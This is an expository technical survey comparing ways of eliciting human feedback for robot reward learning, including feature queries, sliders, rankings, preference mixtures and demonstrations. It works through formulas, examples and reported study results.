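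The published version of the feature formula puts only ΔΦ_f inside the absolute value and leaves the weight outside, which gives wrong results for features the person dislikes. Suppose a driver has a weight of 0.6 on lane keeping and −0.8 on closeness to the other car, and two trajectories differ by 1 in lane keeping and by 2 in closeness. Closeness contributes 1.6 to the gap and lane keeping 0.6, but with β_F = 1 the published formula gives this driver a 10% chance of naming closeness. With the weight inside the absolute value, as above, the chance is 73%. The other version is probably a misprint, because the formula that Basu and colleagues use to estimate real people's noise has the weight inside.

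### One judgement counted twice

The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. In the background section's pair, ΔΦ = (2, −1), A is better on speed and worse on distance. The likelihoods of "A" were 0.881, 0.668 and 0.269, and the likelihoods of "speed" are the same. When two features with positive weights favour different options, choosing A and naming speed both express the judgement that speed outweighs distance.

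Multiplying both likelihoods into the belief gives 0.599, 0.345 and 0.056. The program would reach the same belief if the person had answered the same comparison twice, with an independent chance of error each time. But a real person who has just chosen A will name speed almost automatically, because speed is A's only advantage. The second answer then adds very little information, so the belief should stay close to the 0.485, 0.368 and 0.148 that the choice alone produces.

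Basu and colleagues mention an alternative, in which a feature is a likely answer only if it favours the trajectory that the person chose. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use a formula of this kind to generate reasons for simulated users. If the user chose A, the probability of naming feature f is

exp(θ_f ΔΦ_f) / Σ exp(θ_i ΔΦ_i)

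The signs now matter, so features that count against A become unlikely answers. For ΔΦ = (2, −1), the likelihoods of "speed" are 0.881, 0.891 and 0.731, and the belief after both answers is 0.495, 0.380 and 0.125. The feature answer adds about 0.04 bits to the 0.14 from the choice. If we had assumed independence, it would have appeared to add 0.24 bits.

Basu and colleagues treated the feature answer as independent of the trajectory choice because a person who picks the wrong trajectory by mistake can still be right about which feature matters. A formula that ties the feature to the choice would lead to a wrong inference from such an answer. Raghavan's participant similarly recognised the vocabulary of earnings reports without being able to classify them.

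Simulations are a poor test of the assumption that errors in the choice and the feature are independent. Noise-free answers rule out weights completely, so ruling out the same weights twice does no harm. Noisy simulated users who follow the independent model satisfy the assumption by design. Only real people can give a reason that merely repeats their choice, which may make the program more certain than the evidence justifies.

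### Which pairs become worth asking about

Asking which feature mattered lets a program learn from a pair even when the person's choice is predictable. For the three candidates, a plain comparison with ΔΦ = (2, 1) has an information gain of 0.03 bits, since nearly everyone will answer "A". As a rich query, the same pair has a gain of 0.23 bits, slightly more than the 0.21 bits of a plain comparison with ΔΦ = (2, −1).

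Basu and colleagues instead select queries by expected volume removal, summing over all 14 combinations of a choice and a feature. This objective is still flawed, because identical trajectories make all 14 combinations equally likely and so get the maximum score of 13/14. In the two-feature example, identical clips would score 0.75 and the informative pair (2, 1) only 0.62.

Their pairs come from a fixed pool in which each trajectory is the best one under some reward function, which probably limits the damage. Still, they report that the program favoured pairs whose feature differences were small and concentrated in a few features. They explain this by saying that the feature answer is more useful when few features differ, but the flaw in volume removal would also push the program towards small differences.

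### Simulated drivers

The main simulations ran for up to 40 queries with each of the 20 sets of true weights. To build the pool, Basu and colleagues combined 19 plausible reward functions with 40 road situations, after rejecting reward functions that encouraged crashes. They made 7,000 pairs from the combinations.

In the first test, the simulated users made no errors and the learner treated every answer as correct. Rich queries did better on all four measures of closeness, but by very different margins. The F statistic compares the variation due to the query format with the unexplained variation. Each F can be converted into a rough estimate of the share of variation the format explains, setting aside variation due to the other factors in the analysis.

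| Measure | F | Approximate share explained by format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true weights | 374.02 | 32% |
| Probability of weights close to the true ones | 33.60 | 4% |
| Regret | 10.14 | 1.3% |
| Weight alignment | 4.89 | 0.6% |

Feature answers greatly increased the probability the learner gives to the true weights by eliminating many alternatives. They did much less to improve the single most probable weight vector, which Basu and colleagues use to calculate alignment. A robot that acts on its best guess would therefore get only a small part of the benefit, at least with perfect users.

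Basu and colleagues ran a pilot study to estimate real people's errors. The fitted β for choices was 1.6 with plain comparisons and 5.65 with rich queries. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, that would mean choosing the better one 69% of the time with plain comparisons and 94% with rich queries. Participants also agreed that answering feature queries had made them better at comparing, rating that statement 6.0 out of 7 on average.

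However, β measures accuracy relative to the gap in reward, and the rich queries had smaller feature differences. Someone who chooses correctly 80% of the time has a β of 1.6 if the typical gap is 0.87, and a β of 5.65 if it is 0.25. So the higher figure could come partly or wholly from the choice of pairs, with no increase in the proportion of correct answers. Pairs that differ in few features may also be easier to judge, as Basu and colleagues suggest. An experimenter would have to show the same pairs with and without the feature question to separate these explanations.

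The pilot also affects the next set of simulations, in which the users make errors. Basu and colleagues gave the two formats different choice coefficients, c1 for plain comparisons and c2 for rich queries. A figure caption gives c1 as 5 and c2 as 2, the opposite of the pilot's pattern. If the caption's labels are swapped, the simulated users chose more accurately with rich queries, and some of the advantage of rich queries came from those better choices. If the caption is correct, rich queries still did better in a test that favoured plain comparisons.

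Rich queries were significantly better on all four measures in these noisy simulations, with every F above 335. But the repeated runs produced about 100,000 data points, and in a sample that large, an effect with an F of 335 explains only 0.3% of the variation. The results are strong evidence that rich queries have an advantage in the simulation, but they don't show that the advantage is large.

Another test simulated users whose feature answers were better or worse than the learner assumed. The learner kept β_F at 2.5, which was cautious given the pilot estimate of 3.8, while the users ranged from naming features at random to naming them perfectly. When the answers were random, learning was about as fast as with plain comparisons, and it improved as the answers did. Bad feature answers therefore did the simulated learner little harm beyond wasting a question. But the test included only random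 errors. A person who always names whichever feature is most visible on the screen would mislead the learner in the same direction every time.

### When the person doesn't know

Because explaining a choice is harder than making one, Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know" to the feature query. When someone does, the program updates its belief from the choice alone. They assume people give this answer when no feature stands out, meaning every feature's probability is within 0.066 of an even share. With seven features, an even share is 0.143, so all seven probabilities must be between 0.077 and 0.209.

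They tried this with one set of true weights, averaging over 100 runs. After 40 queries, the probability of the true weights was 0.016 with the option to skip, compared with 0.012 without it. The option also raised the probability of weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8 or 0.9 (the paper gives both figures).

Basu and colleagues then let the program take skips into account when selecting queries, so that it would avoid pairs people were likely to skip. The probability of the true weights fell to 0.003 and that of close weights to 0.23, about as bad as asking no feature queries, although they had expected an improvement. They suspect that volume removal interacts badly with the model of skipping. This suggests offering the option to skip without trying to predict its use, though the evidence comes from only one set of weights.

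The method also discards some information because its update ignores skips. Under the model, a skip means that all the features contribute about equally, which is evidence about θ, just as "About Equal" is in a comparison.

### Ten people and two cars

Basu and colleagues recruited ten students with at least a year's driving experience for their study with real people. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 rich queries, in which they could skip the feature question. The program learned one reward function from each set of answers. The participants then compared the best trajectory under each of the two learned rewards in ten new road situations.

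Participants chose the car trained with rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted and what they expected, for being a car they would like to ride in, and for combining safety with efficiency. They rated feature queries 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and said they would rather answer them than not, despite the extra work.

This study is the best evidence for rich queries, because participants judged the driving rather than the weights and each of them experienced both formats. But it matched the formats on number of queries rather than time. Twenty rich queries require up to 40 answers, and a person could have made more than 20 plain comparisons in the same time. The plain comparisons were also chosen by volume removal, which is a weaker method than information gain.

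Basu and colleagues acknowledge that people will not always be as comfortable with the list of features as their participants were. In *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018) tested whether people could pick out useful features for a robot that sorted groceries into four groups using 84 low-level measurements. With 12 examples, the robot learned more accurately when people selected the measurements than when the selection was automatic. With 100 examples, the two methods were about equally accurate.

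In a follow-up survey, 48 students chose features for three other tasks. Their choices were close to lists that earlier research had validated for playing Pac-Man and for steering a robot through a crowd. They did much worse for a firefighting robot, whose features included the skewness of pixel intensities in a thermal image. Unlike distance to other cars, skewness is a feature few people have an opinion about.

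### What people leave out

When a person explains a choice by naming one feature, *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the features they didn't mention as evidence. In its main task, people choose between mushrooms that vary in six features, such as colour, smell and weight, each with three possible values. The reward is again a weighted sum, but people choose between single objects rather than trajectories.

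They begin by asking about every feature separately: which mushroom the person prefers overall, then whose colour, whose smell, and so on. The program fits the weights by minimising

loss = (1 − λ) · L_choice + λ · L_feature

L_choice penalises the model when it gives a low probability to the person's overall choice. L_feature does the same for each feature, applying the usual choice formula to that feature's contribution alone. λ sets the balance between them, and 0.5 worked best. For a numerical feature, the answer about that feature mainly shows whether more of it is good or bad, while the overall choice shows how the features trade off.

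The program can also ask the person which features mattered and treat the rest as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and adds the resulting pair to its data as a new comparison with the same answer. Suppose mushroom A has the values (0, 1) and mushroom B has (10, 2), where the first feature is poison. If the person prefers A and mentions only poison, the program adds the pair (0, 2) and (10, 1) and records a preference for (0, 2).

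The original choice has ΔΦ = (−10, −1), so a perfectly consistent person's weights must satisfy −10θ₁ − θ₂ > 0. The made-up choice adds −10θ₁ + θ₂ > 0. Together they require θ₁ to be negative and |θ₂| to be less than 10|θ₁|. This means the second feature could not have reversed this choice, though it may still have some weight. But when the program fits the noisy choice formula to both pairs, the lowest loss for any given θ₁ is at θ₂ = 0, so the swap pulls the weight of an unmentioned feature towards zero.

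This is risky if a person doesn't mention a feature only because the options hardly differed in it. For example, if two cars both stay well clear of traffic, the person has no reason to mention collisions. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk by swapping only values already present in the pair. A program that filled in arbitrary values could generate a near-collision and record that the person didn't mind it.

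The fewer features the person mentions, the more new comparisons an answer can provide. If k unmentioned features differ between the options, swapping the values of some or all of them gives 2ᵏ − 1 new comparisons. With six features, mentioning one gives up to 31 new comparisons, mentioning three gives up to seven, and mentioning all six gives none.

Peng and colleagues simulated users for whom all six features mattered, or three, or only one. Combining feature-level questions with swapping led to the fastest learning in every case, with the largest lead when only one feature mattered. Each technique also helped on its own, and plain comparisons did worst. A second task described airline flights by eight features and used explanations that real people had written for an earlier dataset. GPT-4 turned each explanation into a list of relevant features, and the method still beat plain comparisons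 despite the untidy language.

Thirty-six people took part in the final study, 12 for each of three formats: plain comparisons, comparisons with feature-by-feature questions, and the full method with a verbal description. Each answered 30 queries, and the full method again learned best. But Peng and colleagues gave the participants reward functions, taught them to calculate a mushroom's score, and asked them to answer accordingly rather than by their own tastes. People who have the weights in front of them can easily report which features matter, so the study tests well whether people can use the format but gives only weak evidence that they know the reasons for their own preferences.

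The feature-by-feature questions took longer than plain comparisons, frustrated people more and made it harder for them to describe their preferences. The full method did not differ significantly from plain comparisons on any of these measures. This is a little surprising because, according to the paper, the full method includes the feature-by-feature questions and adds a description. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort.

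### Reasons in words

Other researchers have replaced fixed lists with ordinary language or questions about a single attribute. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), the person watches one trajectory and tells the robot how to change it, for instance by moving farther from the stove. The program computes an internal representation of an improved trajectory and treats the instruction as a preference for that trajectory over the original. The person doesn't have to watch a second clip.

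*MAPLE* (2024) combined language with comparisons and inferred preferences better than B-REX, which doesn't use language. Language alone was almost enough to find the direction of the weights, and more comparisons barely improved the estimate. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes a narrower question, in which the person sees two states and picks the one that better respects a single named feature. The robot learns from the answers how the importance of that feature changes with the situation. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot gives the explanation, naming the feature it is unsure about before it asks for comparisons.

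Reasons also help when two features always occur together. Suppose that in every pair the larger object is also the redder one, and that the differences in size and redness are equal. The choice probability then depends only on the sum of the two weights, so no number of comparisons can separate them. Careful selection helps only if the program can find or create a pair in which the two differences are unequal. A person who says "because it's larger" tells the program in one answer which feature mattered.

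Hwang and colleagues designed their experiments around this problem. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour in the training data for each task, and the researchers then swapped the colours. Their method uses a language model to turn the stated reason into a direction in the space where the program represents trajectories. It splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the reward model so that the first part explains the choice. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder must contribute about equally to both trajectories.

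For comparison, they adapted Peng and colleagues' approach by adding the reason as an extra prediction task. The table shows the proportion of pairs that each reward model, trained on two tasks, ranked correctly after the colour swap.

| Training | Picking up the cube | Placing the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Reasons as an extra prediction | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Reasons as directions (strict version) | 0.82 | 0.94 |

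The gain therefore depended on how the program used the reasons, not just on collecting them. The method didn't need a reason for every choice, and its accuracy on the picking task was still 0.78 with reasons for a quarter of the pairs. Doubling the pairs from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised it to 0.91, while the methods in the first two rows improved only slightly. However, in a four-task version, choices alone did better on one of the tasks.

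A program generated all of these reasons, and for the cubes they were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or expensive to collect.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected reasons from people, who compared routes for a simulated off-road vehicle and ticked tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". A small neural network learned from 350 annotated comparisons to predict both the choices and the tags. The vehicle then trained on the learned reward together with an ordinary task reward. Three people judged the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them.

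Nayak and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the learned reward small and stops it from changing abruptly between time steps. The two numbers in each cell are for weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on the learned reward.

| Training | Success rate (%) | Blind preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7 / 65.0 | 33.1 / 23.1 |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3 / 68.3 | 65.4 / 66.6 |
| Choices and penalty | 75.0 / 81.7 | 68.3 / 81.8 |
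| Choices, reasons and penalty | 78.3 / 73.3 | 67.2 / 80.0 |

Adding reasons to choices greatly improved results in the blind judgements and modestly raised the success rate. But using the penalty without reasons did at least as well. Once the penalty was in place, adding reasons raised the success rate at one setting, lowered it at the other, and barely changed the blind judgements. Part of the benefit of reasons may therefore come from steadying a network with little data, which the penalty can do without requiring extra answers.

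## The case for asking how much better, or for a full ranking

People may know how strongly they prefer one option even when they can't name the feature behind the preference. A comparison query doesn't record that strength, so someone who barely prefers A to B gives the same answer as someone who strongly prefers it. Someone who has watched six clips can also rank them all, but a query that asks only for the best one doesn't record the order of the rest.

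*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what knowing the strength of a preference adds. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, they must also prefer B to C, so there is no need to ask about that pair.

### A slider in place of a choice

Wilde and colleagues keep the two trajectories of a comparison query and replace the buttons with a slider. This *scale query* runs from −1, a strong preference for B, to 1, a strong preference for A, with 0 for no preference. They assume that a person who makes no errors moves the slider in proportion to the difference in reward, until the difference reaches some size g and the slider can go no further. The slider position ψ is then

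ψ = θ·ΔΦ / g, limited to the range from −1 to 1

The value of g is the largest reward difference a person would find between any two of the available trajectories, multiplied by that person's saturation parameter α, which is between 0 and 1. Someone with an α of 0.25 pushes the slider to the end for fairly modest differences, while someone with an α of 1 rarely moves it far from the middle. The program learns α together with the weights.

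If the person chooses A in a plain comparison, the program learns that θ·ΔΦ ≥ 0, which rules out half of the space of weights. If they set the slider to 0.5, it learns that θ·ΔΦ = 0.5g, which for any given g rules out every weight vector off a flat surface. If they set the slider to the very end, it learns only that θ·ΔΦ ≥ g, which still rules out more weights than the choice does.

Suppose a person's true weights are 0.8 for speed and 0.6 for distance, and their g is 2. For a pair with ΔΦ = (2, −1) the reward difference is 1, so they set the slider to 0.5. For a pair with ΔΦ = (−1, 2) the difference is 0.4, and they set it to 0.2. The program doesn't know g, but it knows that the first difference is 2.5 times the second:

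2θ₁ − θ₂ = 2.5 (−θ₁ + 2θ₂)

This gives θ₁/θ₂ = 4/3, the true ratio. If the person had just chosen A both times, the answers would show only that the ratio lies between 1/2 and 2. In general, n error-free mid-scale answers fix the direction of n weights if each pair adds new information, while choices can only keep narrowing the range of possible directions.

Wilde and colleagues prove a more modest result that covers every slider position. If a person makes no errors, the weights that fit their slider answers are always a subset of those that fit their choices on the same queries. The worst estimate the program could still make is therefore never worse with a slider. The proof doesn't give the size of any improvement or cover people who make errors.

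### How much of the gain survives noise

To model people who make errors, Wilde and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation σ to the slider position and round the result to the nearest step. Steps of 0.1 give 21 positions. A step of 1 leaves only −1, 0 and 1, which is a choice with an "About Equal" option. They could therefore compare the two formats by changing only the step size in the model.

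The comparison used the ten-feature version of Driver, with 71 sets of true weights, four values of α for each, and σ = 0.1. The program picked its pairs from 200 trajectories, each the best for a random set of weights. It chose them by information gain, at random, or by max regret, which pairs trajectories that would each be a serious mistake if the person actually wanted the other.

| Selection method | Alignment after 20 choices | Alignment after 20 slider answers |
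|---|---|---|
| Information gain | .77 | .86 |
| Max regret | .67 | .76 |
| Random | .64 | .75 |

The slider helped about as much as good query selection did, and the two gains were additive. The paper's appendix also gives the alignment partway through, though its final figures differ slightly from these. When queries were selected by information gain, alignment reached .81 after 10 slider answers and .79 after 20 choices, so the slider needed about half as many queries.

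The neutral answer in this baseline is unusually broad. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns any position between −0.5 and 0.5 into "About Equal", so a simulated user with a clear but moderate preference counts as undecided. The baseline was probably still a fair comparison, because it did slightly better than a strict choice between A and B, and on the original four-feature Driver it reached higher alignment than Bıyık and colleagues had reported for the same format.

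Noise matters more. In a pilot with three people, a noise level of σ = 0.35 best predicted their answers, compared with the 0.1 used in the main simulations. We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that the positions a person would choose without errors are spread evenly along the slider, then calculating how much information one noisy answer gives about the true position.

| Noise σ | Slider with 21 positions | Three-way choice |
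|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 0.35 | 0.9 bits | 0.7 bits |

At the lower noise level, the slider carries nearly twice as much information, which fits the halving of queries in the simulation. At the noise level measured in people, it carries about a third more. In both cases it carries far less than the 4.4 bits that 21 positions could carry. Wilde and colleagues also ran simulations with σ = 0.3, where the slider still improved alignment but barely changed how well the program predicted further answers.

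### Sliders with real people

For their studies with people, Wilde and colleagues recorded 120 trajectories of a Fetch robot serving a drink. The trajectories differed in the drink, the speed, the height of the arm, the orientation of a pan in front of the robot, and whether the drink passed over or behind the pan. Eighteen people compared the formats on random pairs, and 14 compared them on pairs chosen by information gain. Everyone answered ten queries in each format, then set the slider for ten more pairs to test the program's predictions. They also rated the robot's final behaviour and the ease of each format out of 5.

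| Measure | Random pairs: choice | Random pairs: slider | Information gain: choice | Information gain: slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of held-out answers (log) | −51.2 | −36.2 | −46.0 | −28.8 |
| Rating of final behaviour | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Ease of answering | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The slider clearly improved prediction, but the ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly. People found the slider a little harder to use, and they did not find it significantly more expressive, which surprised Wilde and colleagues.

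If the prediction scores are natural logarithms, a program that considered all 21 slider positions equally likely would score about −30. The beliefs learned from choices scored far worse, probably because choices reveal little about α. The program could know which trajectory a person preferred and still be badly wrong about how far they would move the slider. The scores therefore depend on how well the program knows a person's slider habits, as well as their preferences.

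Wilde and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of bias by repeating the test with three slider answers and three choices per person. The slider still did significantly better than choices on random pairs, although half of the new test was still slider answers. They suggest that the task was too easy for the final behaviour to differ. Ten answers in either format were enough to find a trajectory that people rated around 4, so better predictions about the remaining trajectories could not improve the final behaviour much.

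### Rankings and the Plackett–Luce model

Ranking queries avoid the question of how far to move a slider. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, show a person six trajectories and ask them to click on them from best to worst. The program interprets the answer with the *Plackett–Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of the K trajectories, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If ξ₁ is their top choice and ξ_K their last, the probability of the ranking is

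P(ranking) = Π exp(βR(ξ_i)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ_j))

where the product runs over all the positions i, and each sum covers the trajectories still unranked at that point, from j = i to K. With two trajectories this is the ordinary choice formula.

For three trajectories with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, a person picks the best one first with probability 0.67 and then the second best with probability 0.73. The person therefore gives the correct ranking 49% of the time and the reverse 2% of the time. Six trajectories have 720 possible orders, so one ranking can carry up to 9.5 bits of information, though the person has to watch six clips to give it.

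### Learning from people who disagree

Myers and colleagues focused less on speed than on a problem that comparisons may be unable to solve at all. Suppose a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, and the other two are for cooked meals and toys. Reasonable people will disagree about where it should go, and a program that fits one set of weights to all their answers may produce a compromise that suits nobody. The program needs to fit a *mixture*, which is several sets of weights and the share of answers that comes from each.

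*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives a short proof that comparisons cannot always identify a mixture. If half of a population has weights θ and the other half has the opposite weights, −θ, their answers split 50/50 on every pair. A population in which everyone is indifferent would also split 50/50 on every pair, so collecting more answers can't distinguish the two.

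Adding a third option distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. In an example with three drives that differ only in speed (slow −1, medium 0, fast 1), half the people have a weight of 3 on speed, half have −3, and β = 1. When asked for the best drive, they pick the medium one only 5% of the time and each of the others about 48% of the time. Indifferent people would pick each drive a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show more generally that one choice among three options from each person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given a linear reward, enough variety in the features and unlimited people.

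*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) finds that when people must choose one of two options, it is impossible to tell lasting differences between people from guesses by undecided people using anonymous answers alone. The paper stresses that a better statistical method cannot fix this.

This argument assumes that the answers are anonymous. If answers from the same person are grouped together, plain comparisons can separate the two groups in this example, because one person keeps choosing the faster car and another the slower one. This reason for using rankings is therefore weaker for a robot with a single owner. Myers and colleagues reply that learning each person's reward separately wastes data, and that one person can have several sets of preferences, like a timid driver who becomes aggressive when late.

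Myers and colleagues rely on a different theorem, which guarantees that rankings of K trajectories can identify up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! reward functions, where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark means factorial. Rankings of six trajectories are therefore enough for two reward functions, and rankings of eight are enough for six. This requirement is stricter than choosing among three because the theorem does not use the features and lets each trajectory have any reward. The theorem also gives a sufficient number, which may not be the smallest possible.

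In simulations, 100 pairs of users with different weights ranked trajectories of a small spacecraft landing on the moon. A program that assumed two reward functions got closer to the users' true reward functions with more rankings, but one that assumed a single reward function made no progress over 15 rankings. The number of reward functions has to be set in advance, though guessing too high seems safe. When there were five reward functions, assuming seven worked about as well as assuming five, and the only significantly worse assumption was a single reward function.

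Myers and colleagues choose each set of six by information gain, although they point out that the greedy guarantee holds only if all queries are fixed before any answers come in. In a study with 24 people, each query came with a randomly chosen instruction, either to land the spacecraft softly or to keep it in the air as long as possible. The program wasn't given the instructions, so it had to infer both goals from the rankings. Choosing queries by information gain took about 35% fewer rankings than choosing them at random to predict new answers equally well. With 26 people and the banana robot, the reduction was about 10%.

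These studies show that choosing rankings carefully and allowing for disagreement both help. Nobody in them answered pairwise comparisons, so they do not show that ranking six clips is a better use of a person's time than comparing pairs.

### Preferences that change with the situation

*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) considers a driver whose preferences change on the road. Another car cuts in, and the driver brakes to let it through. When the same thing happens a minute later, the driver has lost patience and closes the gap. A program that fits one fixed set of weights would treat the second choice as an error.

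The *hierarchical query* has three parts. The person first watches a clip that shows the initial situation, such as a car merging aggressively. They then compare two ways the drive could continue, and finally two continuations of the one they chose. The second comparison therefore starts from the situation their first answer led to, along with any frustration it caused.

The model gives the person two modes, each with its own weights, θ₁ and θ₂. What they have just watched affects which mode they are in:

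P(mode 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ·Φ(ξ)))

Here ξ is the previous clip and γ is a list of numbers that describes how each feature pushes the person towards one mode or the other. If driving close to other cars makes someone competitive, the entry for that feature will be large. The program never observes the mode, so it calculates the probability of an answer as an average over the two modes, weighted by how likely each mode is after the previous clip. The program updates its belief about θ₁, θ₂ and γ together.

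This method can work with only pairwise choices, despite the result about mixtures, because the program can take into account what the person has just watched. Two opposite sets of weights cancel out when each applies half the time, but if a clip of a rude merge makes one apply 80% of the time, the person's choices after that clip will no longer split evenly. Basu and colleagues show in simulations that the method can work, but they don't prove that it always does.

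The simulated drivers had five features and answered queries from a database of 10,000. The program recovered both sets of weights, even from noisy users, and learned a mode faster when the user was in it more often. Choosing queries by volume removal rather than at random sped up learning for one of the two modes. But γ converged slowly, and the simulations ran for 600 queries or more, each with two comparisons, which is far more than anyone would answer.

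In the study with people, ten drivers began from a belief already learned from 50 hierarchical queries. They rated driving based on their learned weights significantly higher than driving based on altered or random weights. However, the average reward across the ten drivers differed between the two modes by only 6% to 12%, and their ratings did not depend significantly on the mode.

Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving covers only a small range of possible weights, leaving little room for two distinct modes, and that a simple simulation may not make anyone angry. Either could be true. But the study did not compare the two-mode model with a single-reward model, so it provides no evidence that learning how preferences change improves the driving.

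### Getting strength and order in other ways

Kaufmann and colleagues try to learn how strong a preference is without asking. People tend to answer faster when a preference is strong, so the program ranks one person's comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest. It then fits a reward function with the Plackett–Luce model, treating each comparison, rather than each option, as an item whose score is the reward difference between the chosen and rejected options. The program also places an extra item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom of the ranking, which pushes the reward of every chosen option above that of its rejected alternative.

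Comparing response times only within one person's answers keeps a slow reader from being mistaken for an undecided one. If a group contains just one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary choice formula. In tests on artificial data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match a program that used only the choices. Shuffling the response times removed this benefit, so it came from the timing. But the response times were simulated too, and a real person may be slow because the clip is complicated or because they were interrupted.

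Other researchers ask people to rate one trajectory at a time. Ratings can show that two trajectories are both bad, which a comparison can't. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" without treating them as exact amounts. Its method, R4, takes one trajectory from each rating level, ranks them by predicted reward, and penalises the mean squared difference between the predicted ranks and the person's ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Trajectories with the same label can still have different rewards.

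Kharyal and colleagues used simulated ratings to train neural reward functions for six movement tasks, such as making a simulated figure walk. Their rating-based method, R4, learned faster than three comparison-based methods and an older rating-based one in three of the tasks, and reached a higher final reward in four. Every method received the same number of answers, but the comparison methods would have taken twice as much viewing because each comparison requires watching two clips. Part of R4's advantage must come from how it uses the answers, since it also beat the older rating-based method.

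Eight people then gave 100 ratings each for one or both of two tasks. Some used four rating levels and others as many as 12, and R4 again did better than the older rating method. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but did not try comparisons. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reports mixed results from earlier work on turning numerical scores into pairs. Pairs improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning and judging speech quality, but neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

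In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people compare whole groups of clips. A circular chart shows up to about 200 clips, clustered by similar behaviour. The person picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program turns that answer into as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a one-legged simulated robot to hop, spending 21 minutes with this tool and 21 comparing pairs. The group tool produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of them were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Participants found it more useful but harder to use. Robots trained with the group tool scored 61% higher on average, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

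The extra preferences are less useful than the same number of separate answers, because many of them come from a single judgement. Kompatscher and colleagues tested this in simulation by giving every method the same number of preferences. Group comparisons chosen by the program then did significantly worse than plain pairs. Only the version in which the simulated user chose the groups did better than pairs, and the difference was not significant. That version had raised final rewards by 69% when the number of preferences could vary. However, its simulated user chose groups by their true rewards, which is better information than a person gets from a chart.

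Rankings have also been used with features that are not written by hand. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes CMA-ES-IG, which learns from people's rankings of robot behaviours using features extracted from data. The paper also evaluates how people perceive the teaching process, and argues that earlier work neglected this in favour of the accuracy of the final result.

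## The case for starting with demonstrations and mixing kinds of feedback

Choices, rankings and ratings all depend on trajectories that the program generates. If none of them is close to what the person wants, the person can only say which is least bad. In a demonstration, the person produces the trajectory. A comparison also provides at most 1 bit of information, while a demonstration that picks out one of 1,000 distinguishable trajectories can provide up to 10 bits.

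Researchers who favour mixing formats argue that a session should begin with the format that carries the most information and finish with the most precise one. At the start the program knows almost nothing, and a single demonstration can make most of the possible weights unlikely. Later, the remaining uncertainty concerns particular trade-offs, such as how much speed the person would give up for more distance. A well-chosen comparison can settle these trade-offs when a demonstration is too clumsy to do so.

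### DemPref

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, turned this idea into a method called DemPref. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed it further. The person first gives one or more demonstrations ξ_D. The program assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with a higher reward, and forms its starting belief from

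b⁰(θ) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β_D θ·ΣΦ(ξ_D))

where P(θ) is an even spread over all possible weights and the sum runs over the demonstrations. Comparisons then update this belief in the usual way. Demonstrations have their own rationality coefficient, β_D, because a person may judge trajectories well but steer a robot badly. In most experiments β_D was 0.02, against 1 for comparisons, so the program treated demonstrations as very noisy.

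Bıyık and colleagues also prove that demonstrations should come first. The total information is what the demonstrations provide plus what the answers add. The demonstrations provide the same amount whenever they arrive, because the program has no influence over them, but what the answers add depends on when the program asks its questions. Once it has seen a demonstration, it can ask about whatever is still unclear, rather than risk wasting questions on things the demonstration would have shown anyway.

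The proof assumes that the person would give the same demonstration before and after the questions. Someone who has just watched 30 clips may have a clearer idea of what they want, so a later demonstration could be more informative. The proof also treats a series of greedily chosen questions as if it were the best possible series. The result holds for one question, but over a longer series a program without the demonstration could by chance choose a better combination. Bıyık and colleagues point out that choosing questions greedily by information gain has no performance guarantee when each question depends on earlier answers, which revises the claim in *Asking Easy Questions*.

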